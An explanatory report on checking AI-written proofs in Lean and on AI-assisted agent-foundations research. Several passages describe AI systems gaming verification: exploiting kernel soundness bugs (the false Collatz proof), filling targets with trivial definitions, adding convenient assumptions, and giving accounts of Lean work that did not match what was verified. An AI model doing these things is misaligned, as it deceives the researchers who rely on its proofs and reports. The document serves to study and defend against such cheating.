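Lean files can run arbitrary programs while they compile, so a malicious file could alter the target before Comparator reads it. Comparator's guarantee therefore assumes that you haven't already compiled the solution on the same system. An agent that wrote the proof has probably already compiled it, so if you don't trust the agent, the safest option is to run Comparator on a machine the agent has never used, with a fresh copy of the target.

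#### Definitions left for the solver

A target file can leave a definition blank for the solver to fill in. The Manifund applicant plans to do this where other lemmas pin down the meaning. For an open conjecture, a target might look like this:

```lean
def answer : Prop := sorry

theorem resolved : Conjecture ↔ answer := sorry
```

Suppose a solver is meant to define `answer` as either `True` or `False` and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to it. The solver can instead define `answer` as `Conjecture` and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this proof, so its documentation requires an additional check of any definition that a solver supplies. For a yes-or-no question, it is easier to write one theorem for the conjecture and one for its negation, and ask for a proof of either.

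Trivial answers are harder to prevent when the solver has to fill in the definition of a concept. If somebody asks for a definition of corrigibility that gives the right answer for ten example systems, the solver could return a list of the corrigible ones, and a person would have to reject that answer.

### Kernel bugs and independent kernels

Lean (2026) lists several kernels besides the official one, which is written in C++. nanoda and nanobruijn are written in Rust, and lean4lean is written in Lean itself. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug. With nanoda switched on, Comparator's guarantee requires only one of its two kernels to be correct.

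A soundness bug lets a kernel accept a false theorem. On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the bug did not affect Comparator, and a program that could exploit it already had cruder ways to cheat.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI help. According to this conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, but it exploited a gap in the official kernel's checks on certain definitions. The exploit worked even with Comparator, according to Lean's notes on the fix (Lean, 2026).

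According to the developers' account, excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July and reported it that day. The developers pushed a fix one hour later.

Kumar's file had also passed a week-old version of nanoda. That version made the check that the official kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the file exploited both bugs. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the current version no longer had it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. lean4lean shared the official kernel's bug because it had copied that part of the design.

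The episode supports using a second kernel, provided that both kernels are up to date and their code is independent. The August release notes from Lean (2026) list five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could get past Comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. In September, Lean (2026) reported fixing three soundness issues that AI systems had found in deliberate attacks on the kernel. Anyone who relies on an older proof should therefore keep its files and rerun the checks after such fixes.

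Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too, and Rocq's developers keep a public list of theirs. These bugs have rarely ruined anyone's work. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote in a mailing-list discussion started by Matthias Schmalz that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil work, but had seen unrealistic models spoil a lot of it. He wrote this before AI systems began looking for such bugs, but his warning about models still applies directly to agent foundations.

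#### A public wager

After the Collatz episode, two formal-methods specialists publicly bet 256 dollars on whether an AI-generated Lean proof of a false result would fool the Lean community within a year. To count, the proof must pass Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss it, and they must take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The loser will donate the money to a charity the winner chooses.

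The specialist who bet that this will happen, who has a background in security, argues that AI companies will train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and that this kind of training regularly produces models that cheat. His opponent, who writes software that extends Lean, also expects more bugs and cheating but thinks experts will notice. Exploits usually need conspicuous code, and they tend to break when somebody looks at the proof with a different tool. For example, Lean reports an error if you write out the faulty definition from the Collatz file as ordinary Lean code.

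A subtly misstated theorem would also win the bet, even if Lean has no bug. That seems the more likely way to win it, since reviewers have often missed unfaithful statements. An exploit is much easier to hide in millions of lines than in a short file, so that danger is smaller for most results in agent foundations.

### What we still have to trust

Even after all these checks, we rely on Lean's logic being consistent, on at least one kernel implementing it correctly, and on Comparator and its sandbox. We also rely on the compiler that built these programs, the operating system and the hardware. Repeating the check on another machine, as Sutherland did, guards against a fault in one computer but not against a bug in software that both computers run.

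The definitions need the most attention, including any mathlib definitions that the statement uses. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof passed checkers that members of the Lean community had built, but Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians still argued about whether it answered the original question. Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, proposed independent audits of formal proofs, using the example of Flyspeck, a machine-checked proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use to stack oranges.

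### Proofs that exist only in prose

Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced the sphere-packing proof in 1998. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and reported that they were 99% sure it was correct. Because their review had not settled the question, Hales then started Flyspeck, a project to check the proof by machine, which finished in 2014.

Most proofs in agent foundations are far shorter, and a good reader can catch things that Lean doesn't check, such as a definition that fails to capture the intended concept or a result that is already known. But readers get tired, and they tend to trust a well-written argument. OpenAI's withdrawn First Proof solution had looked correct to the people who first checked it. It helps to give the reader a specific task, such as checking every inequality or looking up every cited theorem.

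#### Review by a second model

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, study how to filter AI-written proofs before experts read them. Rejecting a correct proof may lose a discovery, which is worse than wasting a reader's time on a wrong one. They therefore cap the share of correct proofs the filter may reject at a low level, such as 5%, and measure how many wrong proofs it catches.

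OSVerify searches for possible errors and judges them in separate steps. A language model looks for errors in the whole proof, then in each half, then in each quarter, always with the full text available. A validator then assesses each suspected error 16 times, judging whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system rejects the proof if the validator confirms any one suspected error in enough of those assessments.

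Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with simply asking the same model 16 times whether the whole proof was correct. The table gives the share of wrong proofs that each method caught while rejecting no more than 5% of the correct ones:

| Proofs | Asking 16 times | OSVerify | OSVerify with a specially trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
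| First Proof (research lemmas) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

On the research lemmas, 42% of the wrong proofs passed OSVerify without the extra training. If 95% of correct proofs also pass, a proof that had a 50% chance of being correct beforehand has a 0.95/(0.95 + 0.42) chance after passing, or about 69%. A 10% chance rises to about 20%. A proof that passes is therefore worth reading, but the pass alone doesn't justify relying on it.

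Nie and colleagues deliberately used a weak model, gpt-oss-120b, in these tests to imitate problems beyond a model's abilities, so a stronger model may do better. But they chose the rejection threshold using the same proofs on which they measured the results, so the figures are probably somewhat better than they would be on new proofs.

Nie and colleagues also used stronger models to review 11 OpenAI preprints. OSVerify found mistakes in every one, which experts confirmed, but the main results held after corrections. It also found a mistake in a paper on the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory question that had been open for over 50 years. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed it. Nie and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the experts had to rule out in these cases.

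A theorist can copy the method without special software by asking a model to find specific errors in each part of the proof. The theorist can then ask about each suspected error in a new chat, preferably with a model from a different company. A confirmed error may only mean that the proof needs repair, as with OpenAI's preprints.

#### Mechanising the doubtful step

If most of a proof is convincing but one step is not, it may be enough to check that step in Lean. Suppose a quantiliser makes three choices in a row, keeping the best fraction $q$ of the options each time. One step in a prose proof is the claim that any particular sequence of choices is at most $3/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution, or 6 times as likely for $q = 1/2$.

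This is wrong. If each choice is between two equally likely options, the base probability of any sequence is 1/8. The quantiliser always takes the option with the higher utility, so one sequence has probability 1, eight times as much. The probabilities multiply, so the correct factor is $1/q^3$:

```lean
theorem three_choices (p Q : Fin 3 → ℚ) (q : ℚ)
    (hQ : ∀ i, 0 ≤ Q i) (h : ∀ i, Q i ≤ p i / q) :
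    Q 0 * Q 1 * Q 2 ≤ p 0 * p 1 * p 2 / q ^ 3 := by
  sorry
```

Here `p i` and `Q i` are the probabilities of each choice, given the earlier ones. A prover can fill in the `sorry`, or find the counterexample if the statement has $3/q$ instead. The rest of the proof stays in prose. A reader still has to check that the lemma is the one the argument needs. A Lean lemma can differ from the version in the text, as several did in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work.

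### Comparing the evidence

| Evidence | What it rules out | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prose proof passed by a second model | Many errors, though 42% of wrong research proofs passed in one test with a weak model | Any step; the choice of question |
| Prose proof read by one expert | Most obvious gaps and misunderstandings of the question | A subtle error in a long calculation; a citation nobody looked up |
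| Prose proof with the doubtful step in Lean | An error in that step as stated in Lean | The other steps; the match between the lemma and the text |
| Lean proof with machine-written statements, no `sorry` and standard axioms | Gaps in the proof of the Lean statement, barring a bug in Lean | An easier theorem, an extra assumption or a vacuous definition |
| Lean proof with human-written statements, a second reader, Comparator and two current kernels | Also a changed statement, and a bug in only one of the kernels | A mistake that both readers missed; definitions that don't fit real agents |

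## How agent-foundations researchers have used AI provers so far

Over two months in 2026, agent-foundations researcher Abram Demski used Claude to study when one idealised reasoner should trust another. Anson Berns joined the project. Demski asked Claude to verify every result in Lean, but when he released the material he hadn't read the Lean proofs, or even the theorem statements. He calls this "vibe research", after "vibe coding", in which people have a model write software and barely look at the code.

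The reasoners are logical inductors, which Demski uses to model both human intellectual progress and how AI systems improve. This makes "when can people justifiably trust an AI?" a mathematical question. The answer matters for recursive self-improvement, where each AI system helps build the next.

### What makes a logical inductor

A logical inductor's daily prices for sentences must withstand every efficient trader while a slow process proves theorems. To make this exact, let $P_n(\varphi)$ be the price of sentence $\varphi$ on day $n$, and $T_n(\varphi)$ the number of shares that a trader buys that day, with a negative number for a sale. To value the trader's holdings before we know which sentences are true, we consider every world $W$ that is still plausible. Such a world labels each sentence 1 (true) or 0 (false), respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and agrees with everything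 proved so far. The trader's total gain in that world is

$$V_n(W) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{\varphi} T_i(\varphi)\,\big(W(\varphi) - P_i(\varphi)\big).$$

A trader exploits the prices if these gains, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on each day, are bounded below but not above. A trader is efficient if computing its strategy for day $n$ takes time polynomial in $n$.

Suppose the prices of a sentence and its negation are both 60 cents every day. Each day, a trader can sell one share of each for 1.20 dollars and owe exactly one dollar, because exactly one of the two is true. After $n$ days the trader has gained $0.2n$ dollars in every plausible world, and so exploits the prices. A trader who buys a share of an undecided sentence every day does not exploit the prices, because their losses have no limit in the worlds where the sentence is false.

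Orders must also change continuously with the day's prices. A trader who bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or more would place an order at every price. If the order must change continuously from buying to selling, the trader does nothing at some price in between. The logical induction algorithm searches for such prices, balancing many traders at once.

Prices that avoid exploitation are not necessarily worth trusting, and prices worth trusting do not necessarily meet the definition of a logical inductor. For example, quoting a logical inductor's limiting prices unchanged from the first day does not produce a logical inductor, even though those prices reflect everything its slow deductive process will ever prove. Trust therefore needs its own condition. Garrabrant and colleagues had already shown that a logical inductor comes to trust its own future prices, and Demski and Berns ask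 when it should trust another inductor.

### The trust condition

Demski took the condition from philosophy. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) wanted a rule for deferring to modest experts, who aren't certain that their own opinions are the right ones to follow. The obvious rule, adopting whatever opinion you learn the expert has, fails for such experts. Suppose a modest expert would be 90% confident of rain only when it is going to rain. If you learn that the expert is 90% confident, you should be certain that it will rain.

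Their rule, Total Trust, uses a threshold. Let $X$ be any quantity, $E(X)$ the expert's estimate of it, which depends on the state of the world, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ the novice's own expectation. The novice totally trusts the expert if, for every $X$ and every number $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big(X \mid E(X) \ge t\big) \ge t.$$

For example, suppose the world is in state a or state b, and the novice gives each a probability of 50%. The quantity is a payment of 100 dollars in state a and nothing in state b. Dorst and colleagues use two experts like these:

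| | State a | State b |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 100 | 0 |
| Good expert's estimate | 90 | 20 |
| Bad expert's estimate | 20 | 80 |

If the good expert's estimate is at least 90, the state must be a, so the novice expects 100. If the novice knows only that the estimate is at least 20, both states are possible and the novice expects 50. The condition holds in both cases. It also holds for a payment made only in state b, and with two states every other quantity is one of these payments rescaled and shifted by a constant, so the novice totally trusts this expert. The bad expert fails the condition, because an estimate of at least 80 means the state is b and the payment is zero.

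#### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues proved that Total Trust is equivalent to being willing to let the expert make any decision for you. The proof that this willingness requires Total Trust is short. Suppose Total Trust fails, so that for some $X$ and $t$, the novice expects $X$ to be less than $t$ given that the expert's estimate of it is at least $t$. Suppose also that the choice is between $X$ and a fixed payment slightly below $t$. The expert chooses $X$ in exactly the cases where the novice would expect more from the fixed payment, so the novice prefers to decide alone. Proving that Total Trust is enough for every possible decision takes more work.

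It matters that $X$ can be any quantity. In 2020 Dorst had conjectured that a condition on the probabilities of propositions would be enough. Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson located a counterexample with computational methods. There are three states, with payoffs of 29, −3 and −13. The novice gives them probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and so expects

$$0.17 \times 29 - 0.56 \times 3 - 0.27 \times 13 = -0.26.$$

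The expert's estimate is 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the state, so the expert always accepts the gamble. The novice meets the condition for propositions but would lose money, in expectation, by letting this expert decide.

*Local Trust* explains that trusting someone doesn't require them to be well calibrated either. Suppose Alice tells you before each race that a horse has a 0%, 75% or 100% chance of winning. Half the time she says 0% and is right. A quarter of the time she says 75% when the real chance is 70%, and otherwise she says 100% and is right. A ticket costs 72 cents and pays a dollar if the horse wins. If you let Alice decide whether to buy one, you lose 2 cents on average when she says 75% and gain 28 cents when she says 100%, so you gain 6.5 cents on average per race. Without her, you only know that the horse has a 42.5% chance, so you wouldn't buy a ticket. A somewhat overconfident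 AI system could therefore still deserve trust in this sense.

#### A Lean version that nobody can satisfy

Here is a literal translation of Total Trust into Lean, where `π w` is the novice's probability of state w, and `P w v` is the probability that the expert gives to state v when the true state is w:

```lean
def Trusts {W : Type*} [Fintype W] (π : W → ℚ) (P : W → W → ℚ) : Prop :=
  ∀ (X : W → ℚ) (t : ℚ),
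    t ≤ (∑ w with t ≤ ∑ v, P w v * X v, π w * X w) /
        (∑ w with t ≤ ∑ v, P w v * X v, π w)
```

The fraction is the novice's expectation of a quantity, given that the expert's estimate of it is at least t. If the quantity is always 0 and t is 1, the expert's estimate never reaches t, so both sums are empty and Lean evaluates 0/0 as 0. The definition then requires 1 ≤ 0, so no novice trusts any expert, and every theorem that assumes the novice trusts the expert is vacuously true.

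Dorst and colleagues note that they leave a restriction to well-defined conditional probabilities implicit. Philosophers will fill it in without noticing, but it has to be stated explicitly in Lean. Multiplying both sides by the second sum fixes the definition, because both sides are then 0 when the condition has probability zero. Trying to prove a lemma that the novice trusts the good expert from the table would have revealed the fault.

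Adapting the condition to logical inductors requires further choices. Early prices can be very bad, so the inequality can hold only approximately and in the long run. A sharp threshold at $t$ also conflicts with the rule that orders must change continuously. Garrabrant and colleagues use a gradual threshold in their theorem about future prices.

### Two months with Claude

Demski and Berns talked once a week and sent each other their raw AI chats and AI-written summaries. Each could use the other's raw chats to generate a new summary of whatever interested him most. They first translated results from *Deference Done Better* into the setting of logical induction, then examined specific proposals for trustworthy reasoners. Berns concentrated on negative results and Demski on positive ones. They mostly used Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, with GPT-5.5 for an occasional second opinion.

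Demski studied the English versions of the proofs as he would an ordinary paper. He asked the AI how the Lean proofs had gone and whether they formalised what the English text claimed, but did not read the Lean himself. Several times, his questions exposed a big gap between the English claim and what Lean had verified, and he expects that more gaps remain. He doesn't report how many claims he questioned, so we can't work out an error rate.

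A reader could have looked for these gaps directly in the theorem statements. Automatically comparing the proof with a trusted target file would not have helped, because no person had written or checked a target. Demski gives only a "somewhat good chance" that the material contains real results. Until somebody reads the statements, the Lean code should raise that estimate very little.

He also wasn't confident that the work was faster than doing research the old way. It moved his attention from the mathematics to intuitions, which made the two ways of working hard to compare. (Tao had similar trouble measuring his own productivity.) But he felt that Opus 4.8 had passed a tipping point, after which he could "just keep going and keep making progress".

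Understanding the results has been slower than producing them. When Demski posted, he had already spent a couple of weeks going through them and rewriting them in his own words, and he expected to need at least two more weeks for a rough draft. He compares the backlog to technical debt, the extra work programmers create for later when they write code in a hurry, and suggests calling it "intellectual debt". He released the chats, summaries and recordings of the relevant meetings so that others could continue the work, but warned that some of the material was probably AI slop.

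### What can go wrong with a verified model

Demski warns that it is easy to fudge a result by adding assumptions. Suppose Claude has to prove that a novice totally trusts a certain expert and gets stuck. It could add the assumption that the expert is perfectly calibrated in the novice's eyes:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big(X \mid E(X) = s\big) = s \quad\text{for every } X \text{ and } s.$$

Trust now follows in one line, since an average of numbers that are all at least $t$ is at least $t$. The assumption sounds reasonable, and the theorem isn't vacuous because some experts satisfy it. But it excludes the good expert in the table, whose estimate is 90 when the payment is 100, so the theorem would leave out exactly the modest experts for whom Dorst and colleagues designed their condition.

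A proof without such assumptions can still be about the wrong mathematical model. Demski wants the Lean code to match the written explanation, the explanation to match his intuitions, and his intuitions to match reality. Lean's kernel checks none of these. He adds that an elaborate mathematical model used to be some evidence that an economist, say, had thought carefully about a problem. An AI can now produce impressive mathematics for almost any claim, because it will try to do whatever you ask, so such mathematics should reassure readers less.

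#### The limits Demski lists

The model takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Dorst and colleagues' approach can lead to this because, as in causal decision theory, the probabilities of the states of the world don't depend on your choice.

The model also leaves out updatelessness, the idea that an agent should follow the plan it would have chosen before seeing its evidence, even if another action now looks better.

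Self-fulfilling predictions are another problem. Suppose a trusted expert announces that a bank will fail, customers withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If the expert had said the bank was safe, it would have survived. Either announcement would have proved accurate, so trust based on accuracy gives the expert no reason to choose the one that saves the bank. An AI system whose forecasts influenced millions of people would often be in this position.

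Finally, Demski describes the approach as an outer-alignment scheme only. It covers what we should train an AI system to do, but not whether the trained system will pursue that goal. He lists these gaps in an unfinished draft that is also a to-do list for anyone who wants to contribute.

### Natural latents

In other published cases, people defined the concepts, which many researchers consider the harder part, and AI systems then supplied proofs and counterexamples. There are few such cases, and people seldom post failed attempts.

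John Wentworth and David Lorell want to know when two agents that have learned different models of the same environment can translate each other's concepts. Their paper *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions on a hidden variable $\Lambda$ that guarantee a translation. For example, $\Lambda$ could be the bias of a coin, and $X$ and $Y$ two long series of its tosses. If you know the bias, $X$ gives you no more information about $Y$, and you can estimate the bias well from either series alone.

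In practice such conditions hold only up to some error $\epsilon$, measured in bits, and there are two versions. Both require $X$ and $Y$ to share at most $\epsilon$ bits of information once you know $\Lambda$. They differ in how well you must be able to read $\Lambda$ from one of the two variables:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{stochastic:}\quad & I(\Lambda; X \mid Y) \le \epsilon, \quad I(\Lambda; Y \mid X) \le \epsilon\\
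\text{deterministic:}\quad & H(\Lambda \mid X) \le \epsilon, \quad H(\Lambda \mid Y) \le \epsilon
\end{aligned}
$$

In the stochastic version, someone who knows $Y$ learns almost nothing more about $\Lambda$ from $X$, and vice versa. The deterministic version is stronger because each variable alone must reveal $\Lambda$ almost completely. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one with a comparable error also exists, and offered a 500-dollar bounty for a proof. An error of 2 or 3 times $\epsilon$ would be fine.

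#### Two counterexamples from language models

A commenter tried an example in which $X$ and $Y$ are copies of a fair coin toss, each wrong 10% of the time. The errors are linked: with probability 44%, the second copy is wrong exactly when the first is. The commenter had not checked the numbers in detail, but OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 agreed on them, and they are correct. The coin toss is a stochastic latent with an error of about 0.091 bits. Under the deterministic conditions, the error is 0.469 for the toss itself, 0.472 for $X$ and 0.528 for a constant, all more than five times as large. Other latents might have smaller errors, so the example did not refute the conjecture, but it suggested that the conjecture would not hold with a factor as small as 2 or 3.

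After four months of work, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They relied on it when they rewrote their account of the theory in an online post also called *Natural Latents*, then learned that one step was invalid. They couldn't repair it, and a new proof didn't appear until a year later. Checking that step in Lean might have exposed the error before they relied on the proof.

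One reader of the new proof posted a Lean proof with a blueprint, which is a readable outline of how the lemmas fit together. Another reader ran the code and expected to tighten the bound (apparently the multiple of $\epsilon$) to 8.6 and then to below 7.

Someone also proposed a stronger conjecture, in which the new latent must leave $X$ and $Y$ no more closely related than the old one did. A reader who described the subject as "above my head" posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5. In it, $X$ is a fair coin toss, $Y$ is a copy of $X$ that is wrong 10% of the time, and the latent reveals $X$ with probability 1% and is otherwise blank.

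Without any latent, $X$ and $Y$ share 0.531 bits. This latent reduces that to 0.526, and its other stochastic errors are at most 0.0047. A constant can't replace it, because a constant leaves the full 0.531 bits. Any nonconstant function of $X$ and $Y$ leaves at least 0.23 bits of uncertainty for someone who knows only $X$ or only $Y$, which is about 50 times 0.0047. As the latent reveals $X$ less often, this multiple grows without limit, so no fixed factor can work. A nonconstant function can group the four combinations of $X$ and $Y$ in only 14 ways, so a person can check the whole argument by hand.

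### A theorem about universal agents

Golden Handcuffs, a proposal by Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen, makes a universal agent hand control to a human mentor in unfamiliar situations. The agent normally receives high rewards but believes that a catastrophic one is possible. For example, a warehouse robot might have put thousands of boxes on a conveyor belt that never stalled. If the belt then stalls, the robot can't rule out that the world now works differently and that the catastrophic reward is coming, so it calls the mentor. After the mentor has cleared a few jams, stalls are familiar, and the robot can copy what the mentor did.

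This requires a measure of novelty. The moment when the belt first stalls is novel because a short program, "watch the sensor and stop at the first stall", picks it out. We can score a moment by the length of the shortest program that stops there, or by the total weight of all the programs that do, where a program of $n$ bits has weight $2^{-n}$. The scores may differ. If 1,024 programs of 20 bits stop at some moment and no shorter ones do, their total weight is

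$$1024 \times 2^{-20} = 2^{-10},$$

the same as for a single program of 10 bits, although the shortest one has 20.

Levin's coding theorem shows that the two scores agree up to a constant for ordinary programs that print a string. Cole Wyeth asked whether this also holds for stopping programs that can use random bits. *Failure of the coding theorem for randomized stopping machines* (2026) reports GPT-5.6 Sol's proof that it does not, since the gap between the scores can be larger than any constant.

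The proof turns the question into a game. Alice names moments and gives each a weight, and the weights along any possible history can total at most 1. Bob must answer each time with a single program whose weight is at least a fixed fraction of Alice's, and his programs for moments in the same history must not overlap. If the two scores agreed up to a constant, Bob could always answer, but Alice has a computable strategy that eventually leaves him without a legal move, however small the fraction. She can't win just by using up the available weight, because Bob needs only a fraction of what she assigns.

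The result affects how we interpret the safety guarantee, because the rule for calling the mentor uses the total weight, while the easily interpreted bound uses the shortest program. The agent may therefore call the mentor when many long programs together mark a moment as novel, even though no short description explains why.

GPT-6 Astra wrote most of the proofs in the appendix, and Wyeth sketched the remaining one. Claude Fable 5 and Astra drafted the text, and Mikhail Mironov, who did the project as a summer research fellow, edited and rewrote it. The argument is in ordinary prose, so readers have to check it themselves. The result was not new. Earlier work credits a gap of this kind to Mikhail Andreev, in an unpublished manuscript with Alexander Shen, but the people involved know of no published proof. They claim an accessible proof and the connection to Golden Handcuffs as their contribution.

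## Whether to build a machine-checked library of alignment theory

When Demski asked Claude to verify two months of results in Lean, no person had stated those results in Lean. A shared library could provide such statements. People would write the main definitions, theorems and conjectures of alignment theory in Lean now, with `sorry` in place of any missing proof, and provers would fill the gaps as they improve. Whether to start now or wait depends mostly on how long the definitions will last and how fast the work is getting cheaper.

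### Early work in HOL, Agda and Lean

A few researchers tried proof assistants on these questions before language models could help. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar worked on the tiling problem in HOL4. They wanted to use the rule "if φ is provable, then φ", but by Löb's theorem a consistent theory cannot prove this rule about itself for every φ. They assumed that a very large infinite set exists, which let them build a model of HOL's logic inside HOL. Everything HOL proves is true in that model, so they could pass from "φ is provable" to φ. They extended the method to systems that replace themselves with successors by using an infinite series of such assumptions.

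A year later, Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Fallenstein proved several versions of Löb's theorem in Agda, a proof assistant in which proofs are programs. They worked with a small language of their own instead of Peano arithmetic, and one of their examples was that two FairBots cooperate.

Neither project seems to have grown into a library, and Lean cannot import proofs from HOL4 or Agda. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) mechanised agents of the same kind without citing either project.

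In another early case, Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced a Lean 4 proof of a theorem about debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. He called the theorem fairly simple, but noted that the basic setting was now in place for follow-up work.

### The Manifund proposal

In 2026 a mathematician with some Lean experience asked for funding on Manifund to build such a library alone. It could include work by John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and the AI safety organisation LawZero, as well as older MIRI work such as quantilisers and logical induction. The applicant would write the definitions, theorems and conjectures without AI help, in target files with sanity-check lemmas, and leave most of the proofs to AI systems.

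The smallest version of the project would cost 7,000 dollars for two months, including 6,000 dollars for salary and 400 dollars for AI subscriptions. The largest would cost 30,000 dollars for six months. On 28 July 2026 the project had no bids, and no later funding or output seems to be public. This is weak evidence about demand, since a single donor can decide whether such a small project goes ahead.

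Part of the applicant's case does not depend on the theorems. The applicant argues that AI systems will probably become very good at proofs, but that people may not be able to trust advanced systems to translate statements faithfully. Current systems are "only a little adversarial" about definitions, so the applicant wants people to practise writing definitions now. The applicant also suggests testing how well people spot deliberately misleading statements.

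Formal statements written by hand can still be wrong. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, that found human mistakes in 118 of 371 formal statements.

### What mechanising modal agents revealed

Part of such a library already exists. A. M. Berns, apparently the Anson Berns who worked with Demski, published a Lean library called Formalized Agent Foundations in 2026. According to Duclaux and colleagues, one part of it mechanises modal agents with unlimited proof search.

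Duclaux and colleagues mechanised the harder case, in which an agent looks only for proofs up to a fixed length. Their code builds on Saitou and Noguchi's library, adding a bounded version of Löb's theorem and a proof that two bounded FairBots cooperate if the length limit is high enough. It contains no `sorry` and no extra axioms. People designed the definitions and statements, and Claude models wrote most of the Lean.

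A 2022 paper by Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had studied the same agents, but it listed properties that the proof system should have instead of choosing one. Lean needs a definite system, so Duclaux and colleagues had to choose the language, the axioms and a way to measure the length of a proof.

These choices helped them answer a question from the 2022 paper about what happens when the bounded FairBot plays CupodBot. CupodBot is FairBot's mirror image, since it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. In the new system, swapping the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns each bot into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, because it would first need a proof of the false statement that its opponent cooperates. FairBot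 therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates.

The argument depends on every symbol adding one to the length of a proof and on the system including one axiom in both orders. With different conventions, the exchange might lengthen some proofs past the limit.

Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the 2022 paper. One of its programs defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Let p mean that this program defects, and q that its opponent does. It looks for a proof of ¬p → q, which is the same as p ∨ q, so

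$$p \leftrightarrow \Box(p \lor q).$$

If p has a proof, so does p ∨ q, and the program then defects. This gives □p → p, and p follows by Löb's theorem. With a high enough limit, the program therefore defects against everybody, even CooperateBot, although the 2022 paper claimed that it cooperates with CooperateBot. The refutation is short enough to do on paper, so finding it didn't require Lean, but a library with an entry for every match gives people a reason to check each one.

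### Formal Conjectures as a model

Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* collection shows how a library can be useful with most of its proofs missing. It has 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open conjectures and 2,923 solved problems. The rest are mainly tests and basic facts. Only 42% of the solved research problems have a known formal proof. Each entry has an informal version, a Lean version and a label such as "open" or "solved", and links to any long proofs, which are kept in other repositories.

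An equivalent for agent foundations could start with statements like these:

| Entry | Label | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Two FairBots cooperate | Solved | Short, using the Lean version of Löb's theorem |
| The quantiliser's cost bound | Solved | A few lines of Lean |
| A novice totally trusts the good expert in the two-state example | Test | A short calculation |
| A logical inductor's prices for provable sentences approach one dollar | Solved | On paper only; needs lemmas on polynomial time |
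| The coding theorem fails for randomised stopping machines | Solved | In prose, mostly by an AI system |
| The smallest factor relating the errors of stochastic and deterministic natural latents | Open | A Lean proof exists for a larger factor |
| The no-coincidence conjecture, in both versions | Open | None, and there may never be one |
| Nine matches between bounded agents | Open | Lean proofs of what each possible answer would imply |

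The last row comes from Duclaux and colleagues, who settled 69 of the 78 matches among twelve bots. The other nine depend on an unsolved question about how briefly a proof system can prove that it has no short contradictions. For each of these nine, the library has a theorem that gives the outcome both if a certain short proof exists and if it doesn't. For concepts such as corrigibility, the collection would contain only lists of example systems until somebody proposes a definition to test against them.

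#### Bounties

The Manifund applicant also suggests paying bounties for Lean proofs. A sponsor would publish a target file, and anyone could submit a solution, which the sponsor would check with Comparator before paying. This would have suited the bounty on natural latents, since Wentworth and Lorell missed an error in their own proof and could just as easily have missed one in a submitted proof and paid for it.

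A bounty also rewards people for finding mistakes in the target, because somebody will claim the money if a misstated theorem has a trivial proof. The sponsor could offer a smaller sum for showing that a statement is faulty, since finding the fault would still improve the library. It would also be sensible to wait a few days before paying and to check the proof with up-to-date kernels, because Comparator at first accepted the false Collatz proof.

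Judging by the AutoformBench results, a lemma or a known theorem would realistically cost a few hundred dollars. An open problem that experts have tried hard to solve could cost tens of thousands, as Epoch's Erdős solutions did.

### How much work a small library would take

Zhang and colleagues' learning-theory library has about 30,000 lines and took 500 supervised hours, or 60 lines an hour. Suppose we want a library of modal agents with four bots (CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot) and unlimited proof search. The line counts below are guesses:

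| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Definition of a modal agent and of a match | 300 |
| The four bots, with sanity-check lemmas | 400 |
| Proof that every match has exactly one outcome, using the fixpoint theorem | 1,000 |
| All ten matches, including each bot against itself | 800 |
| Connection to what Peano arithmetic proves | 1,000 |
| **Total** | **3,500** |

At 60 lines an hour, this takes about 58 hours. At the applicant's lower salary of 3,000 dollars for a full-time month of about 160 hours, it would cost around 1,100 dollars. Berns's library probably contains some of it already.

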